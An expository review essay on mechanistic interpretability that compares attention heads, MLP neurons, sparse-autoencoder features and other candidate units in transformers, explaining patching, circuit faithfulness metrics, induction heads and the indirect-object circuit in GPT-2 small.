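# Which parts of a transformer to study in mechanistic interpretability

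## What can be studied inside a transformer, and how the choice is judged

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which computations a trained neural network performs and restate them as an algorithm that a person can follow. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A trained transformer is a collection of large matrices, and nothing in them marks where one step of the algorithm ends and another begins, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. The usual candidates are attention heads, neurons, directions in the space of activations, pieces of the weight matrices, and whole layers. Researchers disagree about which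 to prefer, partly because they judge the candidates by different standards.

### One block of a transformer

A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It begins by looking up a vector for each token in the input. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last position's vector into logits. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. If r_(i-1) is the vector at some token position before block i, the vector after the block is

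r_i = r_(i-1) + a_i + m_i

where a_i is the output of the attention layer and m_i the output of the MLP layer, which takes r_(i-1) + a_i as its input. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and a layer can influence later layers only through what it adds. The final vector is thus the original embedding plus the output of every layer. Because the unembedding is linear, the logits split into the same sum, provided one treats the rescaling step before it (layer normalisation) as fixed. An analyst can then read off how much each component contributed directly to the score of a particular next word.

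An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, uses them to average the transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. Software usually joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, which formally justifies treating a head as a unit.

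The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by an output matrix. The entries just after the nonlinearity are the neurons. Each neuron has an input direction, which acts as a pattern detector, and an output direction, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. The layer's output m_i is therefore a weighted sum, n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + …, where n_u is the activation of neuron u and w_u is its output direction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) uses "neuron" only for values that have just passed through a nonlinearity, while *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses it for any coordinate of any activation vector. A published comparison "with neurons" may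 therefore not involve MLP neurons.

### How many candidates there are

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has been a standard model to study in this field. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four for every dimension of the stream, which is a common ratio.

| Candidate unit | Number in GPT-2 small |
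|---|---|
| Attention and MLP layers, taken whole | 24 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 768 at each site |
| Directions in the residual stream | unlimited |

Testing units one at a time takes 144 runs of the model per input for heads and 36,864 for neurons, which is slow but possible. But units rarely work alone, and there are 10,296 pairs of heads and about 679 million pairs of neurons. With larger groups, there are soon too many combinations to test exhaustively, even for heads.

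The example that recurs most often in this literature is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification. The paper's explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The choice of unit shaped the result, because the paper set out to explain the heads and did not intervene on the MLP layers in its experiments, although knocking out all MLP layers after the first destroyed the behaviour.

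### Why a unit may stand for several things

Neurons in language models are inconvenient to study because few seem to respond to just one recognisable property of the text (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Most are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads usually serve several purposes too.

Superposition is one proposed reason that a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, often taken to be a direction in activation space. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that compressed a vector x of synthetic features into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and were trained to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh +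 b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With two dimensions and five features that were always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was absent from most inputs, the network represented more than two, so their directions could no longer all be at right angles. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. Sparse features are seldom active together, and a negative bias followed by the ReLU removes small amounts of interference. A version without the ReLU never used superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy models to real networks.

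Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Three features in a three-dimensional space could lie along perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to all three features, even though the space has enough dimensions for each feature to have its own neuron.

Whether to expect features to line up with individual coordinates depends on the part of the network. If we rotate the residual stream and build the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, the model's outputs stay exactly the same, but each coordinate now holds something different. There is therefore no more reason to study coordinate 300 of the stream than any other direction. Rotating the neurons would change the outputs, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Neurons therefore form a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the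 architecture itself singles out. This makes it sensible to ask what a particular neuron stands for, though there may not be a clear answer.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

If features are directions and there are more of them than dimensions, a researcher needs some way to find them. The most widely used tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the assumption behind it: each activation vector is a sum of a few items from a large, unknown set of feature directions. An encoder maps an activation vector x to a much longer vector c, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from c. In the form that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives for the encoder, with the matching decoder beside it, the two steps are

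c = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec c + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of c. Without the penalty, the network could copy x through its many spare units, and we would learn nothing. The penalty makes most entries of c zero on any given input. A heavier penalty leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary feature, a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of c measures how strongly that feature is present.

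A dictionary feature is a product of this second training run, so claiming that it corresponds to something the original model uses requires separate evidence. The reconstruction is also imperfect. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model, the leftover error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They kept the error as an additional term so that the sum still equaled x exactly. Their dictionaries held 64 times as many directions as the activation vector had dimensions. The same ratio in GPT-2 small would give 49,152 directions at a single site, which is more than the number of neurons in the whole model.

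### Intervening on a unit

Watching a unit's activations shows what they correlate with. Researchers overwrite the activations during a run to learn whether the output depends on them.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The simplest way is to set the unit's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the unit's average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and used averages instead. They averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which erased who gave what to whom but preserved the fact that a name stood there. Averages can also mislead. Rai and colleagues explain that if a unit's activations lie on a circle, their mean is the centre, a value the unit never takes. Resampling avoids this by inserting the unit's actual value from another input.

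Activation patching does the same with a deliberately chosen pair of inputs. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". The researcher runs the model on both, stores the activations from the plural run, then repeats the singular run with one unit's activation replaced by its plural value. With m standing for log P("are") − log P("is"), the unit's indirect effect is

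IE = m(singular run with the unit set to its plural value) − m(singular run)

and a large positive number means that the unit carries information about the number of the subject. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign. Computing this exactly costs a run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates it for all units at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of m. The estimate is good for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers, where Marks and colleagues preferred a slower method that averages gradients along the way from one value to the other.

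Patching a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour, while patching a clean value into a corrupted run tests how far the unit is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name instead. Someone who tested only for necessity would have concluded that the Name Movers were unimportant.

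### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of units and their connections that accounts for a behaviour. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Writing C for the circuit, M for the full model and ∅ for the model with everything ablated, the formula of Marks and colleagues is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The baseline of 0.5 is subtracted because a fully ablated model may still favour the right answer, and the circuit isn't responsible for that part of the score. Older papers often omit this step. Wang and colleagues, for example, reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance because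 it fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56.

The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, although it is usually described as a share. It rises above 1 when the circuit omits units that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit tested on the same kind of three-person sentence on which it was found. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore separate two aims in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One is to find the units that help performance, where a higher score is better. The other is to match the model, including its harmful units, where any distance from 1 counts as an error. They also point out that the contrasting input partly defines the task. If the corrupted sentence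 swaps in a random name, the circuit explains why the model chooses "Mary" over a random name, rather than over "John".

A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which suffices, each scores 1 on faithfulness. Completeness tests for this by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Marks and colleagues compute the faithfulness of the remainder, which is ideally 0. With the numbers above, a remainder that still produces a logit difference of 0.85 scores (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1, which would be good. In the model with parallel circuits, the remainder would score 1. Wang and colleagues use a harder test, in which the circuit and the full model must behave alike after any subset of the circuit's units is removed from both. Random subsets of their 26 heads revealed no problem, but a search for the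 worst subset found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### What makes one kind of unit better than another

Researchers repeatedly cite four properties to defend their choice of what to study, often under imprecise names. Each property can be stated as a claim that an experiment could contradict.

A unit is modular if one can change the job it does without disturbing other jobs. To test this, one intervenes on the unit and measures both the target behaviour and a range of unrelated ones. The target behaviour should change as predicted, and the others should stay the same. Heads are not modular just because they add their outputs to the residual stream separately. The backup heads in GPT-2 small have their own weights, but their contributions change when the Name Mover heads are removed.

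Repetition means that the same kind of unit, or the same function, recurs across layers. Every block has heads and neurons, so the kinds always recur, but finding out whether a function recurs requires scoring every unit in every layer on a fixed task. Wang and colleagues, for instance, checked how often a head's output matrices turn a name into a high score for that same name. The three heads they call Name Movers, which are in two neighbouring layers, did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

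Concentration is how few units carry a behaviour. Researchers can count the units needed to reach a set faithfulness, such as 0.8, or plot faithfulness against circuit size, as *MIB* does from 0.1% of a model's connections up to all of them. The comparison is only fair between units of similar capacity. An SAE's error term is a full vector with hundreds of dimensions, so counting it as one unit, the same as a single neuron, makes the circuit that contains it look more concentrated than it is.

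A stable unit keeps the same role across inputs, tasks and refits, which are models retrained with the same architecture and data from a different random start. To test stability across inputs, researchers find a circuit on one phrasing of a task and score it on another. To test it across tasks, they check whether the unit does the same job when the model performs a different task. To test it across refits, they have to match units by function, because the ninth head of layer 9 in one model need not correspond to the ninth head of layer 9 in another.

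*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares units of causal analysis using three further, practical criteria. The first is whether all the units can be listed, which is possible for heads and neurons but not for directions. The second is whether all the relevant information must pass through them. It must pass through the whole residual stream between two blocks, taken across all positions, but it can bypass any single head. The third is whether the units are native to the model or were learned on top of it, since the extra training may introduce errors and accidents of its own.

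No candidate has to satisfy all of these criteria, and some of them conflict. For example, the entire residual stream after layer 10, treated as a single unit, is native, trivial to list and a perfect bottleneck. It accounts for any behaviour with one part, but it isn't modular at all, because it also carries everything else the model is doing. A learned dictionary may split that vector into narrower pieces, but it introduces reconstruction error, and its list of units depends on how it was trained. Concentration and stability can also conflict within one kind of unit, because pruning a circuit to the fewest heads that handle a single sentence template discards the heads that other templates might need.

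## The case for attention heads

Researchers who study attention heads usually begin by pointing out how few there are. GPT-2 small has only 144. Because heads add their outputs separately, an analyst can work out each head's contribution on its own. Heads also take the same form in every layer, so a method developed on one head applies to the rest. Each head produces an attention pattern, the set of weights it places on earlier positions, which shows directly where its input comes from.

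Elhage and colleagues developed this position in *A Mathematical Framework* by studying transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They focused on heads because these had no counterpart in the image-recognition networks that earlier circuit research had analysed, and removing everything else kept the mathematics simple. They had also made much less progress with MLP layers. They call the omission a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because many heads interact with them, attention alone can explain less than the remaining third. In defence of the approach, they argue that ordinary models also contain circuits made up mainly of heads, and that large models form some of the same heads as the toy ones.

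### Where a head attends and what it copies

A short derivation makes the division of labour among a head's four matrices exact. Let x_i be the residual stream vector at position i. The head multiplies it by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i, k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i

In GPT-2 small, x_i has 768 entries and the three new vectors have 64 each, so each matrix is 64 × 768. The attention score between a destination position i and a source position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

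s_ij = q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

A softmax turns the scores for all positions up to i into positive weights A_ij that sum to 1. (Implementations usually divide the scores by a constant first.) The head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, which is 768 × 64:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The four matrices therefore matter only through two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K is the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_OV = W_O W_V is the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends there. Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because the head's queries, keys and values are vectors of 64 numbers. A head's output thus lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, a twelfth of the residual stream's 768. Two heads can easily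 write to subspaces that do not overlap, in which case they need not interact. This is a structural reason to expect heads to be separable, though any particular pair may not be.

The split also makes small models easy to analyse. Suppose we run an attention-only model once, store its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. If we ignore layer normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, and we can find each head's contribution by multiplying matrices. In a one-layer model, this gives two tables per head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first contains the attention score for each pair of destination and source tokens. The second contains the effect of each source token on the logit of each possible next token.

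These tables predict some odd mistakes. If a single head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The preposition affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", and the OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights, which is good evidence that the split describes what the model computes. The model is still hard to grasp, because a single expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression.

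### Induction heads

In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again later, the induction head predicts "Potter" as the next word.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Potter" to the "Harry" before it. It adds to the stream at "Potter" the information that the preceding token was "Harry".
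2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Harry" and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. The key at "Potter" now carries "Harry", so the two match and the score is high.
3. The OV circuit copies the token at the attended position, which raises the logit of "Potter".

If there was no earlier "Harry", the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing. The mechanism needs no stored knowledge that "Potter" tends to follow "Harry". Elhage and colleagues tested this on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also found strongly positive eigenvalues in both of the heads' circuits, which is typical of matrices that map tokens to themselves, but they caution that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. A later correction to the paper showed that the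 mechanism was less simple than first described, since two of the induction heads relied on another head that attends to the last several tokens.

Composition complicates the claim that heads are few. An induction head uses an earlier head's output in its keys. A head can also use an earlier head's output in its values, which lets it move information that the earlier head has already moved once. The pair then behaves like an additional head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. GPT-2 small has 9,504 possible pairs of heads in different layers, and chains can be longer than two. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues speculate that they matter much more in larger models.

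### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues moved from toy models to a complete language model and traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. It works like activation patching but changes a head's output only along chosen routes to a later component, so the measurement excludes indirect effects through other heads.

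Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits directly. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary". These Name Mover heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers next looked for heads that influence the Name Movers' queries and found four. Patching those four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so they are called S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. The researchers then traced the values of the S-Inhibition heads back to earlier layers.

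| Class of head | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | "went" | first "John" | records at "went" that "John" preceded it | attends to the previous token in random sequences |
| Duplicate Token | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name has occurred before, and where | attends to repeated tokens in random sequences |
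| Induction | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route | matches and copies in repeated random sequences |
| S-Inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" | patching increases attention to the first "John" |
| Name Mover | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of the name | output matrices copy names in over 95% of cases |
| Negative Name Mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name | output matrices suppress names in 98% of cases |
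| Backup Name Mover | final "to" | varies | copies a name when the Name Movers are missing | appears in path patching after the Name Movers are ablated |

Copying the token that the induction heads attend to would produce "went", which is no use for this task. Unexpectedly, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by altering the position signal in the output of the induction and duplicate token heads. This had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%. They did not establish how the induction heads produce the position signal. Anyone who identified these heads on repeated sequences and assumed that they always predict the next token would misunderstand their role in this circuit.

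The circuit's faithfulness of 87% is also weaker support than it sounds. A smaller circuit that omits two of the seven classes, the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit missed it by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation. It did worse in tests that removed whole classes of heads, although a deliberate search for damaging removals exposed large gaps in both circuits.

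A better argument for the circuit is that it led to a correct prediction. If the model picks out "Mary" because only "John" occurs twice, mentioning "Mary" a second time should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

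Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways. But those features also make it an easy case. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found few heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

### Heads in a larger model

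More recently, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, answers whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which do so when they clash. They had expected the model instead to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

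*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found induction heads across the layers of the same model, including some that accept an approximate match. In a poem, one such head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound at the end of the line, while its OV circuit copied the line break, just as any induction head copies the token it attends to. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The division into QK and OV circuits thus remained useful far beyond the toy models, and it traced the approximate matching to the QK circuit.

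### What an attention pattern leaves out

Critics of this approach argue that it is easy to read too much into attention patterns. A large weight doesn't mean the head moves much information. When nothing in the text matches its query, a head often places its attention on a default token whose value vector is close to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector before they inspect a pattern. The result better reflects how much the head moves, but researchers still have to examine the OV circuit to find out what information it moves.

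The pattern also doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends between places that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country when one of them is foreign, and in 98% of these the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head looked much less orderly in ordinary text. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the stream at "a", which no one could have inferred from the two tokens alone. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

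### Several jobs in one head, one job in several heads

A more serious objection is that a head may be the wrong unit to study. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them. It also points to successor heads, which copy tokens and complete acronyms as well as turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and 1 into 2.

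Luger and colleagues give an unusually clear example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Previous work had identified an early head that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the one before. On a broad sample of text, the same head also connects the two tokens that make up a year (1 and 776 in 1776) and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours fall into separate clusters, so they are probably not a single behaviour. The head also attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later years, which neither the attention patterns nor the analysis of individual examples had indicated.

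But a head that seems to do several things may do one thing that is hard to describe. Another head in the same study helps the model pick the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and it is also active in sentiment classification and dialogue. In each case, it appears to attend to content the model has marked as relevant and then copy it. Its activations form one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues guess that the head has a single function, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to test on new examples.

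Heads can also be polysemantic for a different reason than neurons. An MLP neuron writes along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head's output can span 64 dimensions, so the head can write unrelated results in different directions, and later components can tell them apart from its output alone. A polysemantic head is therefore not in itself evidence of superposition.

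Attention superposition is the hypothesis that several heads jointly implement one behaviour while each also takes part in others. If it is true, inspecting heads individually will mislead even a careful analyst. Researchers disagree about how good the evidence is. In a constructed example that He and colleagues cite, five attention behaviours shared two heads. They also trained a replacement for the attention layers of real models and report that about 25% of the units it learned correspond to more than one original head. Luger and colleagues, writing a year later, say they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model.

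The two groups seem to apply different criteria. In He and colleagues' replacement, one unit handles induction for the word "you". Two heads of the original model share that function almost equally, and both are recognisable induction heads. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is difficult to interpret from any single head and becomes clear only when several are considered together, so this example would not qualify. The 25% figure also depends on the assumption that the model uses the learned units. It shows that heads share work, which is a weaker claim than that no individual head makes sense.

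### Keeping attention but changing the unit

Researchers who accept much of this criticism have recently developed several methods for finding smaller units inside the attention layer. One is to train an SAE on the layer's output. He et al. explain that each feature's activation is a sum of contributions from every head and source position, so one can see which heads produced it and which tokens it came from. Such SAEs provided some of the early evidence for attention superposition, because several heads often contributed to the same feature. They do not explain the attention patterns, which are computed and applied before the SAE receives its input.

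He and colleagues' own method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces the whole attention layer. It is trained to predict the original layer's output from the same input, using thousands of small heads and keeping only the most active ones at each position. Each small head reads one number from every source position and writes along a single direction. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 small heads replaced each layer's 12 heads, with 64 active per token. The researchers kept the QK circuits at their original 64 dimensions because shrinking them markedly reduced performance. To save parameters, they had groups of 64 small heads share one QK circuit, but the replacement still had eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

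The new units were about as interpretable as SAE features. He and colleagues had a language model score explanations of both kinds in 24 comparisons across layers, and Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and no differently in 15. The method recovered induction, name-moving and successor heads, often in narrower versions. It also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, where they used its units to explain how the model moves numbers in simple sums. In "36+62=", three units carried the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now lets users generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine attention units from the same research team with transcoders for the MLP layers.

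Kamath and colleagues left the heads in place and decomposed their attention scores instead. They first trained SAEs on the residual stream, so that each x_i becomes a sum of feature directions d_f multiplied by their activations a_f(i), plus a bias and an error. Because the score is linear in both the query position and the key position, it expands into a sum over pairs of features:

s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) d_fᵀ W_QK d_g + terms containing the bias and the error

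If feature f has activation 2 at the destination, feature g has activation 3 at the source, and d_fᵀ W_QK d_g is 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Sorting the pairs by how much they add shows which ones contribute most to the head's attention to that position. A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer, so the analyst can see which heads to examine.

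They applied this to a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends with another "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" favored names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In French, the model completes "the opposite of small" with the word for "big", but when the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, it produced synonyms of "small". These results are stronger evidence than a plausible reading of an attention pattern, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the output changed accordingly.

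However, the method explains attention scores, and the softmax makes a head's attention to one token depend on the scores of the others too. A head may attend to a token mainly because the others had low scores, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such cases. The SAE error can also hide part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question, they showed that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature but could not fully trace how the model had computed that feature.

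Other researchers look for small subspaces instead of dictionary features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into low-rank components and reports how much of an attention score those components leave unexplained.

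None of these methods has yet produced a convincing replacement for the head. Luger and colleagues note that attention-output SAEs and Lorsa both build their outputs from single directions, which may split one behaviour into many. The results of He and colleagues fit this concern, since their list of units includes separate induction heads for "ve", for surnames and for abbreviations. There are also about 6,000 units in every layer, so the argument from small numbers no longer applies. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention behaviours need several dimensions, perhaps two to six and perhaps nearly as many as a full head. They suggest starting with the head that handles line breaks, years and long words. Finding weights for three separate heads, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce the original head's output would provide at least one case in which smaller units of attention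 can replace a real head.

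## The case for the MLP layers

The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and about four fifths of each block's parameters in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Even a complete account of the attention heads would therefore leave out most of the model's parameters.

MLP layers can also compute things that heads cannot. With a fixed attention pattern, a head only averages vectors and multiplies them by matrices. These operations are linear, so they can't detect that two things are present together. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can detect that both are 1 by computing ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Researchers who want to know how a model combines "Texas" with "capital" to get "Austin" therefore tend to look in the MLP layers.

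### MLP layers as key-value memories

An early and influential reading treats the MLP layer as a memory. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues wrote the layer's output for an input vector x as

MLP(x) = Σ_u f(k_u · x) v_u

where f is the nonlinearity, k_u is the input direction of neuron u, and v_u is its output direction. (The formula omits bias terms.) They called k_u a key and v_u a value, since the layer adds v_u to the extent that x matches k_u.

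Like an MLP layer, an attention head compares a vector with keys and adds up values. But the head computes its keys and values from the current text, while an MLP layer's keys and values are fixed weights, so they can hold only what the model learned in training. MLP activations also don't have to sum to 1, as a head's attention weights do, so any number of key-value memories can contribute at once.

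Geva and colleagues collected the training examples that most strongly activated individual keys and had people look for patterns in them. Keys in the lower layers tended to match shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, and those in the upper layers to match topics and meanings. The researchers then multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings to give every token in the vocabulary a score. In the upper layers, the highest-scoring tokens were often ones likely to immediately follow the key's pattern.

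The same calculation gives a neuron's direct effect on a prediction. Let e_t be the unembedding vector of token t. If we ignore layer normalisation and any effect through later layers, neuron u adds f(k_u · x)(v_u · e_t) to the logit of t. For example, if the activation f(k_u · x) is 2 and v_u · e_t is 1.5, the neuron adds 3.

This reading later encouraged researchers to edit individual facts in MLP layers, but it doesn't establish that each memory holds one recognisable thing. Geva and colleagues themselves said that a layer's output combines many memories and that later layers refine it.

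Many current models, including Llama 3.1, use a gated MLP, in which each value has two keys:

n_u = SiLU(g_u · x) (p_u · x), with SiLU(z) = z σ(z)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can too. A neuron's activation may be large and positive on one kind of text and large and negative on another. Researchers on both sides of the dispute about MLP layers accept these formulas but disagree about whether a single term of the sum is a good unit of analysis.

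### Neurons, and where to measure them

By 2025, most researchers who traced fine-grained circuits had given up on neurons as too polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they gave up too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues used a subject-verb agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues' work on SAE features. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The model should prefer "are" after the first and "is" after the second. The benchmark has four templates, some of which put a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

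For each template, Arora and colleagues scored the units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 training pairs, kept the k highest-scoring units, and set all the others to their average activation. They measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs, using the logit difference between the two verb forms. They varied k to see how many units of each kind a good circuit needs.

Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the entries of an MLP layer's neuron activation vector, h, instead of the entries of the layer's output, m. In this model, h has 14,336 entries. The output matrix, also known as the down-projection, turns h into m = W_down h, which has 4,096 entries. Earlier comparisons between SAE features and "neurons" had used the entries of m.

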